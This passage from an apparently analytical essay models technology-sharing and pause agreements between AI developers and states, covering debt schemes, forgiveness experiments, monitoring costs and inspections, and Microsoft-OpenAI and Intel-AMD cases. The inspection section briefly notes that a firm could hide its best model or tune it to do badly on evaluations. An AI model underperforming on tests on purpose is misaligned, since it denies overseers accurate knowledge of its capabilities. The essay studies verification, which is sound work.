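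The simplest solution is to use tokens. The partner that receives a favour gives the other a token, and a partner with no tokens left can't receive another favour until it has done one itself. Neither side needs to know whether the other really had nothing to give.

The number of tokens is limited, because a partner that already holds many has little reason to earn another one that it won't spend for a long time. Suppose that in each period either partner has a 20% chance of being able to help the other, but never both at once. Helping costs 1 and is worth 2 to the other. With a discount factor of 0.95, the partners can have at most two tokens between them. If they had three, the partner holding two would refuse to help. With a discount factor of 0.99 they can have five. (This calculation is not from the papers on favours.)

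In this example, partners with N tokens miss one in every N + 1 opportunities to help, because one of them has run out. Partners with two tokens therefore miss a third of their opportunities, and more patient partners with five tokens miss a sixth. Even honest partners lose this much, because chance determines who gets to help whom.

Hauser and Hopenhayn, in *Trading Favors*, improve on tokens by letting how much a favour counts depend on how much one partner already owes the other, and by letting debts shrink or grow with time. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, likewise find that partners do better if a debt can shrink after uneventful periods than if it stays the same until someone repays it. A partner that has had no chance to repay then doesn't remain in debt indefinitely. But if debts shrink too quickly, a partner can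 wait for them to disappear.

In a technology-sharing agreement, the laggard can't repay the leader with technology, but the leader can still be allowed to deliver late. Suppose the leader may fall up to D deliveries behind before the deal ends, and must use any new discoveries to catch up. This lowers an honest leader's chance of running out by as much as starting with D more discoveries in reserve would. On the three-period schedule with a starting gap of two, bad luck ends the deal 8% of the time if no late deliveries are allowed, 3.4% if the leader may fall one behind and 1.5% if it may fall two behind.

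The drawback is that a dishonest leader can also withhold D deliveries before the laggard responds. The laggard could ask for two discoveries in place of one that is very late. But a leader that is far behind on deliveries because of bad luck may then see no prospect of catching up and end the deal. Forgiving some overdue deliveries would keep it in the agreement, as in the favour models.

Debt also doesn't remove the laggard's temptation to race once the two developers are level. A limit on debt therefore has to account for how long the laggard is willing to wait, as well as how unlucky an honest leader might be.

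Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell also find that in some settings, partners can cooperate more if they occasionally punish both sides at once, as in a cartel's price war. So an agreement can combine debts with suspensions. The leader may owe a delivery or two, and a suspension follows only if it owes more.

### Partners who all do research

When allied laboratories pool their discoveries, each can't be sure whether the others are working hard or leaving the research to their partners. The partners in Curello's model have this problem because they can't see each other's effort, and improvements to their shared technology arrive at random and vary in size.

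If all partners follow the same strategy, then in the only equilibrium each bases its effort on how good the technology already is. Partners can't punish each other when a long period passes without improvements, because each improvement draws effort away from research until research stops. Near that point, no future cooperation is left to lose, so threatening to withdraw it doesn't deter anyone. This weakens any threat made slightly earlier, and so on back to the start.

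The partners stop doing research much too early because each counts only its own benefit from an improvement. In one of Curello's examples with five partners, that benefit is a fifth of the total, and they stop when the quality of the technology reaches about 0.6, although the group would do best to continue until it reaches about 3.

More patience doesn't solve this, even if partners can use different strategies. If improvement sizes are exponentially distributed, Curello's formulas imply that two extremely patient partners can achieve at most 82% of the best possible total, and five can achieve at most 45%. In many other repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost full cooperation.

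A deal between a leader and a laggard is less vulnerable to this problem. The leader wants to reach TAI anyway, so the laggard doesn't need to pressure it to keep working. The two sides in Stafford and Trager's model also never learn that TAI is close, so they never know that cooperation is about to end. If real developers could tell that TAI was close, their threats might weaken in the way Curello describes.

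Besides bad luck and laziness, a partner may be silent because it is refining an improvement in secret. Curello allows for this in an extension to an earlier version of the paper. In one equilibrium, nobody discloses anything until one partner's hidden improvement is large enough, and then all research stops. If there are many partners and improvements vary a lot in size, the partners do better this way than in the equilibrium where they must disclose everything immediately. A group of laboratories that treated every quiet period as a breach would rule out this better equilibrium.

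### How people respond to possible mistakes

Experiments can show whether people punish bad luck as readily as these models require. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 participants play a repeated game in pairs. In each round, a player could pay to give the other a larger benefit, or do nothing. The computer had a 1 in 8 chance of reversing each choice. Players knew when their own choices were reversed, but they saw only what their partner did, not what the partner had intended. After each round there was a 7 in 8 chance of another, so a game lasted about eight rounds on average.

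The benefit was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost. When the benefit is 1.5 times the cost, cooperation can't be an equilibrium, and players cooperated 32% of the time. With larger benefits, they cooperated between 49% and 61% of the time.

When the benefit was at least twice the cost, players continued to cooperate 63–67% of the time after a partner failed to cooperate for the first time. In a version without errors and with the largest benefit, they did so only 42% of the time. Many players said afterwards that they had assumed the first offence was a mistake. Once players had started to punish, they resumed cooperation in only 18–33% of the rounds where they could have.

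The researchers then estimated which strategies people were using and how many points each would earn against the others. The table shows four of these strategies. Tit-for-two-tats punishes only after two offences in a row. The lenient grim trigger ends cooperation for good only after three consecutive rounds in which at least one player didn't cooperate.

| Strategy | Benefit 2 times the cost | Benefit 2.5 times the cost | Benefit 4 times the cost |
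|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Lenient grim trigger | 9.0 | 14.7 | 29.2 |
| Grim trigger | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Never cooperate | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |

The grim trigger did badly because the computer's errors soon set it off. When the benefit was four times the cost, it earned 19% less than tit-for-two-tats. This rests on the finding that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, which seems fairly solid. FORRT's replication database entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

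But tit-for-two-tats worked partly because hardly anyone took advantage of it. It isn't an equilibrium, because a player facing it can gain by cooperating only every other round. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that not cooperating in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more when the benefit was 2.5 or 4 times the cost, but they found no clear sign that anyone did this.

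A leader with a team of lawyers and strategists would probably notice such an opportunity. In the suspension example, suppose the laggard overlooks a single miss and ends the deal for good only after two in a row. If the leader withholds a delivery right after a successful one, it gains 2 and loses only about 0.8, since it will probably deliver the next one. It will therefore withhold. The laggard can't fix this with a harsher penalty, because ending the deal for good is already the harshest. If it wants to overlook some misses, it has to count them over a longer period, as it would with a debt limit.

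The experiment also differs from a sharing agreement in its errors and stakes. The computer could turn a selfish choice into a generous one, but a leader can't deliver a discovery by accident. A laggard also has to guess how often an honest leader would find nothing, whereas the players knew the exact error rate. Forgiving too readily lost a player a few points, but it could lose a laggard the race to TAI.

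Fudenberg and colleagues also describe an experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette that is closer to the cartel problem, because players saw only a noisy signal of their partner's choice. These players mostly based their decisions on the latest signal alone, so people's willingness to look further back may depend on what they can see.

Some players never learned that cooperation would earn them more points. When the benefit was at least twice the cost, between 9% and 16% of participants refused to cooperate in more than 85% of their rounds. Refusing lost them points when the benefit was 2.5 or 4 times the cost, but they had little chance to find out because they hardly ever tried to cooperate. Each participant played about eleven games, with different partners. Two governments would have only one relationship to learn from, so they could misjudge each other for much longer.

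## How much monitoring an agreement needs

Any penalty depends on someone noticing the breach. Stafford and Trager examine an extreme case in the hidden-research version of their model. The laggard must do no research, but the leader has no inspectors and learns of secret work only if it causes an accident.

### When secret research doesn't pay

A laggard that cheats can't use a secret discovery without the leader noticing. It therefore earns nothing from the discovery until the leader delivers the same knowledge or the laggard starts racing openly. If an accident exposes the secret work, the deal ends and both sides race.

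Stafford and Trager find by computation that the laggard sometimes gains by cheating. The leader can foresee this, so it never agrees to share in those cases. In other cases the laggard does better by keeping its promise, for instance if transformative AI is probably many periods away, or if accidents are likely or severe.

These examples are calculated from the model's rules and are not in the paper. In the earlier case, where a discovery yields 0.9 per period and the gap is two, keeping the deal is worth −2.4 to the laggard. If accidents never exposed it, secret research would be worth 5.9. The laggard's best plan would be to work in secret until it drew level, then race openly with two discoveries the leader didn't know it had. Cheating remains the better choice unless the chance of accidental exposure is above about 45% per period. Below that level, a deal that works when both sides see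 everything fails if the leader relies on accidents alone to reveal cheating.

If a discovery pays only 0.4 per period, however, a 4% chance of an accident that exposes cheating is enough to deter the laggard at a gap of two. At a gap of three or more, cheating is unprofitable even if nobody could discover it. The laggard would be paying for research that mostly duplicates what the leader will deliver anyway, and it would gain little by revealing its extra discoveries early.

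Accidents are hard to rely on because a careful cheat has fewer of them. Stafford and Trager accept that secret tests would probably be smaller and safer than open ones, but reply that the laggard still has to pay for its research. That is sometimes enough to deter it, as in the example with a payoff of 0.4, though not in the one with 0.9.

They also think the leader can tolerate some cheating. A laggard that knows it could get away with a little secret research may be more willing to sign, and the leader may not mind much if the research stays small. The leader would probably notice the hiring and purchases needed for a large secret programme. This is plausible for a programme on the scale of the leader's own, but a small programme may also be dangerous. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the laggard's own research is only as fast as the leader's would be if the leader had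 1.7% of its computing power. The laggard still catches up with a halted leader in a year, because it also copies what the leader has already done.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

Most breaches come to light eventually, so how much monitoring an agreement needs depends on how much a party can gain by cheating before then. Fudenberg and Koh analyze this gain for two AI firms that agree on restraint. Those firms don't share technology, so the result applies to a sharing agreement only by analogy.

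Each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, up to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Under restraint, both firms advance exactly as fast as safety research. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys what it has built. A firm that discovers a breach starts racing too, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead until a disaster ends the game.

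The following numbers use the paper's formula but are not in the paper. Suppose that a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and falls at a rate of 1 with its rival's. The discount rate is 3, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed. Restraint by both firms is then worth 1/(3 − 0.5 × (2 − 1)) = 0.4 to each. Let h be the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster arrives once a firm is ahead of safety research, and let L be the lag. For a constant hazard, cheating is worth

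1/(1.5 + h) − [1/(1.5 + h) − 1/(2 + h)] × e^(−(1.5 + h)L).

With h = 0.75, this is 0.444 − 0.081 × e^(−2.25L), which rises with the lag L and reaches 0.4 when L is about 0.27. Restraint fails if the lag is any longer.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which restraint holds | Extra profit from the lead built in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | none | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |
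| 1 or more | any | – |

The lags are measured in the time a firm needs to gain one unit of capability at full speed, so they don't translate directly into months. The last column is easier to interpret. It shows that at a hazard of 0.75, restraint holds as long as a cheating firm can't secretly build a lead that would raise its profit by more than 30%.

In the table, monitoring is useful only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both firms would rather race each other than hold back together, so they have no agreement to enforce. At 1 or more, neither firm gains by racing, even if its rival never reacts. Between these levels, the firms fear a disaster enough to want restraint, but not enough to hold back regardless of what the other does.

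A sharing agreement requires the leader to hand something over on each delivery date, so the laggard at least has grounds for suspicion soon after the leader starts withholding. The leader has no similar scheduled check on whether the laggard has started secret research, so it needs inspectors more than the laggard does to learn of a breach quickly.

### When faster news makes it harder to stop

Inspectors can also make an agreement harder to start. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh quote these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why such a pause is hard to arrange.

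In the model, two firms develop at full speed until they stop permanently. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still developing. Each firm would like to stop if the other does too, but fears its rival may be a type that never stops. When one firm stops, the other learns of it after a random delay.

The firms can both stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news helps the firm that goes first, because its rival learns sooner that it has stopped. But it also makes it harder to get both firms to stop at an agreed moment, because each risks less by continuing until it sees the other stop, and so is more tempted to wait.

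In one of the paper's examples, better monitoring first removes the chance of stopping early and then restores it. Each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance (odds of 0.09 to 1) that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3, neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If it takes less than 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

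The restoration is only partial. Even if news travelled instantly, the paper's bound allows a 30% chance that two firms never stop when both are willing to.

This effect occurs only when the firms distrust each other a lot. With the paper's parameter values, it appears only if each firm thinks there is roughly a 7% to 12% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the firms trust each other more than that, faster news never removes the possibility of stopping. If each firm is certain that its rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, even when news takes almost 15 units of time to arrive on average.

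Very distrustful states could face the same problem when a sharing agreement begins. If the laggard can check within days whether the leader has started to deliver, it has a reason to keep its laboratories open until it has checked, and the leader has a similar reason to wait for the laggard. They could reduce the temptation to wait by dividing the first exchange into small steps, so that neither risks much by going first. Going first is also less dangerous than in the paper, where stopping is permanent, because real laboratories can reopen.

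### What monitoring costs and what it is worth

So far, we have assumed that monitoring is free. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes its cost and examines whether two countries would pay it. Both countries pause their research on more capable AI, but either may secretly resume. If inspectors find the breach in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the two race.

In the paper's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly resumes gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, and 1 if somebody does. Let m be the rate per month at which inspectors would discover a breach, and w the number of months in which the other side can still respond. The chance of discovery within that window is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

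3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This requires at least a 32% chance of discovery, or mw of at least 0.383. Inspections have to be more intensive when there is less time to respond.

Each country must also prefer the agreement to racing after subtracting the cost of monitoring. Each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and the paper sets each country's monitoring cost at 27 times the monitoring rate. Neither will therefore accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries per month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months long.

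The window is the laggard's catch-up time, so it shrinks during the pause as computing power grows.

| Months into the pause | Months left to respond | Discoveries per month needed to deter | Cost to each country (worth paying up to 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

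After month 18.9, the window is shorter than 6.89 months. Inspections could still deter cheating, but they would cost each country more than the pause is worth to it. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the countries never start the pause. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering cheating, the agreement can last only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

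These dates depend heavily on assumptions. The payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the 12-month window for responding to a breach by the leader are all chosen for illustration. The window stays fixed in the main example, but if it also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement may fail after 12.4 months. The laggard's initial 12-month catch-up time comes from a scenario. Computing power is assumed to double every six months, and if it doubled every three, the last workable date would be month 10.9. The model also leaves out false alarms, which real inspectors would certainly raise.

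The model also assumes that a laggard wins something decisive by passing the frozen leader. In the paper's simulation, a leader that never reacted to the breach would still restart on schedule and reach the final milestone first. If only finishing first mattered, the laggard would gain much less from cheating. The example therefore fits rivals that could use a temporary lead before either finishes, perhaps for a military advantage.

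The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If a treaty freezes capability but lets both sides keep buying chips, the time available to respond shrinks. In this model, freezing computing power too would stop this. Matched safety research also helps, because it makes the pause more valuable without speeding up secret research. In the paper's illustration, it makes the agreement last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

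The window starts out shorter if the two countries are more alike. A laggard six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. The countries could then never begin a pause at the baseline cost of monitoring, but they could at half that cost.

Deterrence is also a weak standard. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To keep that below 10%, a cautious government would need monitoring that, at the start of the pause, discovers cheating at a rate of 0.19 times per month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. This would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

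The threat to restart the race must also be believable. In the main example, a country that discovers a breach gets 1 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so it races. But if a race is as dangerous as in the paper's takeoff scenario, where it ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would rather wait. No amount of monitoring can then deter cheating, because discovery has no consequences. Safety research makes a race more survivable over time, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. In this scenario, at the baseline cost, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

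The leader doesn't pause under a sharing agreement, so a laggard that cheats needs longer to catch up, and the leader has more time to respond. But the two sides may have little to spend on monitoring. In Stafford and Trager's example with a discovery payoff of 0.9 and a gap of two, the leader gains only 0.8 in present value by sharing instead of withholding, while the laggard gains about 2.2 by staying out of the race. Under the model's rules, the laggard might therefore have to pay for most of its own inspection, because it could pay at most about 0.2 per period for monitoring and the leader about 0.07. A period of research costs 1.

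### What inspectors could check

AI development leaves several kinds of evidence. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes the inspections in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a pause between the United States and China. Each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train AI models only in audited clusters. The two countries would also make their research transparent.

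Computing power is the most physical of the things an agreement might monitor. Large data centres need many chips, a lot of electricity and a building. Inspectors can compare the chips they find with purchase records, and the electricity a site uses with the work its owner reports. They are much less likely to find a small cluster, or a small part of a large one that its owner has officially assigned to customers. Even a complete count wouldn't show whether the chips were serving customers or training a model the agreement forbids.

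Training records can show when a training run started, how long it lasted and how many chips it used. An inspector can compare them with the data centre's capacity and look for unexplained hours. If the records account for only 70% of the available chip time, the developer has to explain the other 30%. A developer could falsify its records, but it would have to make them consistent with the chips, the electricity bills and the customers' accounts.

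Research logs track the technology covered by the agreement more directly than a data centre's records do. A new training method may come from many small experiments, none large enough to stand out in those records. The logs would show what a team tried and what it did next. However, they are the easiest records to leave incomplete, because a researcher can discuss a good idea without writing it down.

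Inspectors can also test models that a developer hasn't released. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, such as METR, could work inside a firm and track its internal progress. A rival would then learn of a breach sooner. The evaluator could report that the firm's best internal model had improved without explaining how. But a firm could hide its best model or tune it to do badly on the tests. A model's score also doesn't show how many transferable discoveries went into it.

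Public releases are a poor substitute for this kind of access. Suppose a developer builds a more capable model but decides not to release it after it does badly in safety tests. A rival that looked only at the developer's products would see no sign of progress.

A case like this would also raise the question of what the leader owes, since it may have learned a lot from a model it considers too dangerous to release. If the agreement covers only released models, the leader can avoid sharing by delaying releases. But an agreement that covers everything the leader has learned may require it to hand over a method it doesn't yet know how to use safely. A rule that the leader shares older discoveries and keeps the newest would at least give it time to test a method before sharing it.

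### Inspecting effort and inspecting results

The agreement forbids research effort by the laggard, so inspectors should look for that effort and don't need to find out whether it succeeded. A prohibited training run is a breach even if the laggard learned nothing from it.

The leader is harder to monitor, because honest and dishonest leaders both do research. An inspector who looks only for results has to show that a discovery doesn't exist, but a leader who is withholding one can appear to have no results just by keeping quiet.

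A laboratory's records can help to show whether it has failed to make progress or is hiding a breakthrough. A laboratory that has spent a year failing should have a year of failed experiments, chip use that matches them, and plans that changed after each failure. One that is hiding a breakthrough may have logs that stop just when the results became interesting. It may also have moved many of its chips to a project whose earlier results don't seem to justify them. To fake a year of bad luck, it would have to run useless experiments on real chips, which would slow its own work.

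An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this could help. In the earlier case of a leader with nothing in reserve on the three-period schedule, an honest leader misses about 22% of its deliveries, and a miss raises the laggard's suspicion from 5% to about 20%.

Now suppose inspectors examine the leader's records after each miss. If the leader is hiding a discovery, they find signs of it 80% of the time, and if not, they raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 leaders, 50 withhold and about 205 honest ones miss. After a clean report, about 10 withholding leaders and 195 honest ones remain, so the laggard's suspicion returns to about 5%. After an alarm, there are 40 withholding leaders and about 10 honest ones, so it rises to about 80%.

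The laggard could then excuse a missed delivery after a clean report and impose a penalty only after an alarm. An honest leader, which misses only through bad luck, would trigger the penalty in about 1% of delivery periods instead of 22%. Without inspections, the penalties needed to deter withholding would reduce an honest leader's payoff by at least 28% of what it could gain by cheating. With inspections, even by the far-from-perfect inspectors in this example, the reduction would be under 2%.

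The argument depends on records that the leader can't easily fabricate. It works best if inspectors collect them continuously, because a leader that only has to explain its experiments after a miss has time to prepare a convincing story. It works less well if important discoveries come from a few people thinking, with no unusual use of chips. AI systems that do research would make monitoring harder because they can try many ideas quickly. But they also run on chips, and a developer can log their work more completely than a conversation between two scientists.

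### When transparency is dangerous

Inspectors learn things that the parties didn't agree to share. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman (2020) that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can itself threaten a country's security. The paper's model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so it leaves this danger out. If the danger is serious, countries will choose less monitoring than the model suggests, and the agreement will end sooner.

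Monitoring is especially awkward when the thing to protect is knowledge, because inspection can reveal it. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but an inspector who reads a laboratory's research logs may learn the method that the laboratory is supposed to deliver in two years. The laggard would then have the method early, without giving anything in return, and would have less reason to stay in the deal. A list of data centres could also help a rival sabotage them.

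Information about who is ahead can be dangerous even if it reveals no methods. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states racing to deploy a powerful technology. Each has a given level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The winner deploys the technology, and a disaster that harms both states is more likely the less capability the winner gave up for safety.

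If the states can see each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart, in which case the race affects their choices less and both can take more safety precautions. If they find that they are close, both take fewer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when states know each other's capabilities, rather than only their own, the race is more dangerous on average only if small leads are very likely to decide the winner. Otherwise it is safer.

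A close race can be very dangerous. In the limiting case where the state with the better performance always wins, the leader's chance of deploying safely is its lead in capability divided by the states' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a state minds losing to its rival. If enmity is 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.5 has a 44% chance of causing a disaster when it deploys, and a leader ahead by only 0.1 has an 89% chance.

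The paper's historical examples suggest that better information about a rival can either slow a country down or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, so better information might have slowed the US build-up. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that its rival's satellite programme was further along than it had thought, and the United States sped up its own.

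These examples fit the model, but they can't show how often each effect occurs. In the model, each state also chooses only once, so neither can use what it learns to punish a breach. Stafford and Trager point out that information is more valuable when rivals interact repeatedly, because they need it to make their cooperation depend on each other's conduct. A sharing agreement has this benefit while it lasts. But if it collapses after a run of missed deliveries, both sides will know that neither is ahead, and the race that follows may be the most dangerous kind.

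Secure hardware could reduce the cost of inspection. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the chip's owner can't read or alter, and can prove to outsiders which program ran. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies this to an inventor who needs to show an idea to an investor but fears the investor will steal it. The two sides run AI agents in the sealed area, where they can examine the idea and agree on a payment without revealing the idea to the investor first.

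A leader and a laggard could use the same method to investigate a missed delivery. They would agree on an inspection program, which would read the leader's complete research logs inside the sealed area, report only whether the leader had a discovery that it owed, and erase everything else. The laggard would learn whether the miss was innocent without seeing the leader's other secrets.

A sealed program that examines the leader's logs is only a partial answer. In the *NDAI Agreements* model, full disclosure is possible only up to a certain value, because a sufficiently valuable secret is worth the cost of breaking the hardware. Few secrets would be worth more than the latest steps towards TAI, and a state can spend far more on an attack than a dishonest investor can. The leader would also physically control the chips in its own laboratory. The program can examine only the logs that the leader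 gives it, so inspectors would still have to count chips and check chip time to make sure no important experiments were missing from the logs.

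## What four sharing agreements show

Four real agreements contain parts of the trade in these models, though no two rivals have made exactly that trade. Microsoft and OpenAI could go to court over their deal, and so could the chipmakers Intel and AMD. The Soviet Union and China had no court to enforce theirs, and the members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have none in practice. For each agreement, we can ask what the parties promised, what the weaker one could see, and whether any trouble came from withholding, bad luck or a change of interest.

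### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft is the larger company, but OpenAI has been ahead of it in frontier AI. Microsoft invested an initial $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Microsoft also had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the companies defined as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

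The difficulty was who would decide that OpenAI had reached AGI. *Microsoft and OpenAI Revise Deal for Cloud and IP Access* recounts that a decision by OpenAI's own board could have affected Microsoft's access to later models. OpenAI could therefore gain by announcing a discovery, whereas a leader in Stafford and Trager's model can gain by hiding one.

In October 2025 the companies gave outsiders the final say. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights now depended on the type of technology:

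- It kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models that OpenAI built after AGI.
- It kept its rights to research until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research meant the confidential methods used to develop models, and it included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use.

After October 2025, reaching AGI would no longer have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's models. But it would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its access to research and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which The Irish Times puts at 20%. If OpenAI had sales of $50 billion a year, having AGI verified a year earlier would have saved it about $10 billion. The panel would have had to apply a vague definition with a lot of money at stake.

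The October terms also said Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which implies the earlier agreement had restricted this. So for a time the partnership looked quite like a technology-sharing agreement, with a leader that shared its methods and a laggard that held back.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research covered unreleased models, so OpenAI couldn't avoid sharing a model just by not releasing it. As the cloud provider, Microsoft also had a good idea of how much computing power OpenAI was using. But a right to a method is of little use to a company that doesn't know the method exists. In October 2024 The New York Times reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had complained to an OpenAI employee that new technology was arriving too slowly. The complaint doesn't establish whether OpenAI was withholding anything, because its researchers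 may simply have been too busy to write up their work for Microsoft.

The terms in force in late 2026 date from 27 April, when Microsoft (2026) announced a second revision. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* lists the same terms. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, whatever progress the company makes, and the agreement no longer contains the AGI clause. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

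This is the same solution as a delivery every K periods. The companies' obligations now depend on the calendar instead of on a breakthrough that one of them would have to declare and experts would have to verify. Neither company now gains under the contract by arguing about whether AGI has arrived.

Microsoft is also losing access to OpenAI's frontier research, which matters more in a race. OpenAI said it was winding down transfers of this research, except for what Microsoft needs to commercialise the technology. Microsoft can still use OpenAI's finished models, but it will learn less about how to build the next one.

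The order of events fits the theory that a leader shares methods only with a rival that isn't racing. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI in October, and OpenAI announced the end of most research transfers six months later. By June, Microsoft had its own frontier models (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). But neither company gave this as the reason for the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* relays a report that the trigger was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would violate their contract. Microsoft questioned the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

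The trouble therefore came mainly from a change of interests. OpenAI had outgrown a single cloud provider, and Microsoft no longer wanted its rights to depend on AGI. They could settle this peacefully partly because Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 reorganisation, so it gains when OpenAI does well elsewhere. The relationship also remains lucrative. TecStudio's *Microsoft revela receita de US$ 10 bilhões com OpenAI em um trimestre* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft had earned $10 billion in one quarter from its agreements with OpenAI, almost 11% of its revenue. Rival states can't buy shares in each other, so they would need another way to make one side benefit from the other's success.

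### Intel and AMD

In the early 1980s Intel wanted a second manufacturer for its 8086 microprocessor because it hoped to make the chip's design the market standard. In February 1982 it signed a ten-year technology exchange agreement with AMD. The Supreme Court of California's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp.* (1994) describes what happened next, based on an arbitrator's findings.

Either company could offer the other a product. If the other accepted, it received the information and licences it needed to make the chip and paid the developer a royalty. The developer also earned the right to make one of the other's products. A formula based on size and complexity set each product's value in the exchange. The companies could therefore measure technology in units, a problem Stafford and Trager leave open for AI. But the formula couldn't determine whether a product was good enough to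 accept.

AMD gave up working with another chipmaker, Zilog, to join the agreement with Intel. AMD saw the agreement as a joint venture that would save both companies from duplicating research, but Intel saw it as "little more than an armed truce".

In mid-1984 Intel decided it wanted to be the only maker of its next processor, the 386. AMD could earn the right to make the 386 only if Intel accepted enough AMD products, so Intel decided to stop accepting them. It kept this secret for about two years. The court quotes Intel as stating, "Our strategy is to keep talking." As long as AMD expected to make the 386, it would stay on Intel's side, and customers would expect a second supplier.

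AMD could see only that Intel kept turning down its chips, which was weak evidence of bad faith. An appeal court's earlier opinion, *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corporation*, records the arbitrator's finding that the chips were inferior and that Intel had sound business reasons to reject them. But Intel made no real attempt to agree on specifications for one graphics chip, partly because accepting it might have meant giving AMD the 386. So Intel was acting in bad faith, but it might have rejected many of the same products anyway. AMD's problem was partly that its own development work had produced too little to trade.

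The arbitrator found that Intel had no duty to hand over the 386, because a party didn't have to act substantially against its own interest. But Intel did have to negotiate reasonably to make the relationship work, and end the agreement if it couldn't. It breached this duty by pretending that the exchange had a future.

The arbitrator also blamed AMD for its slow response. By mid-1985 AMD had inferred that Intel wouldn't accept the products that could earn AMD the 386. It could have sought arbitration then, or begun to reverse engineer the 386 (work out its design by taking it apart) when the chip became available in July 1986. Instead it waited until April 1987 to seek arbitration and didn't produce its own version until March 1991. The detection lag was therefore about a year, but AMD took almost six more years to get back into the race, whereas a laggard in Stafford and Trager's model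 re-enters it at once.

The arbitration lasted four and a half years and included 355 days of hearings. The arbitrator was sure that AMD had lost something but called the damages "immeasurable". He awarded AMD $1 for the breach of good faith, plus a permanent free licence to any Intel technology in AMD's version of the 386. AMD also got more than $10 million plus interest for other breaches.

On 30 December 1994 the Supreme Court of California upheld the licence by four votes to three. It ruled on how far an arbitrator's powers extend and didn't re-examine whether Intel had acted in good faith. The majority held that a remedy is valid if it has a rational relationship to the contract and the breach. The dissenting judges pointed out that AMD got better terms than the contract offered, since it would pay no royalties.

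By then more than ten years had passed since Intel's secret decision. The Los Angeles Times expected the ruling to have little effect on the microprocessor market (*Intel Suffers New Setback in Latest Court Decision on Arbitration Case*, 1994). Legal proceedings eventually established what Intel had intended, which AMD couldn't have proved from outside. But two AI developers that rely on a court could easily finish their race before it rules.

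### The Soviet Union and China

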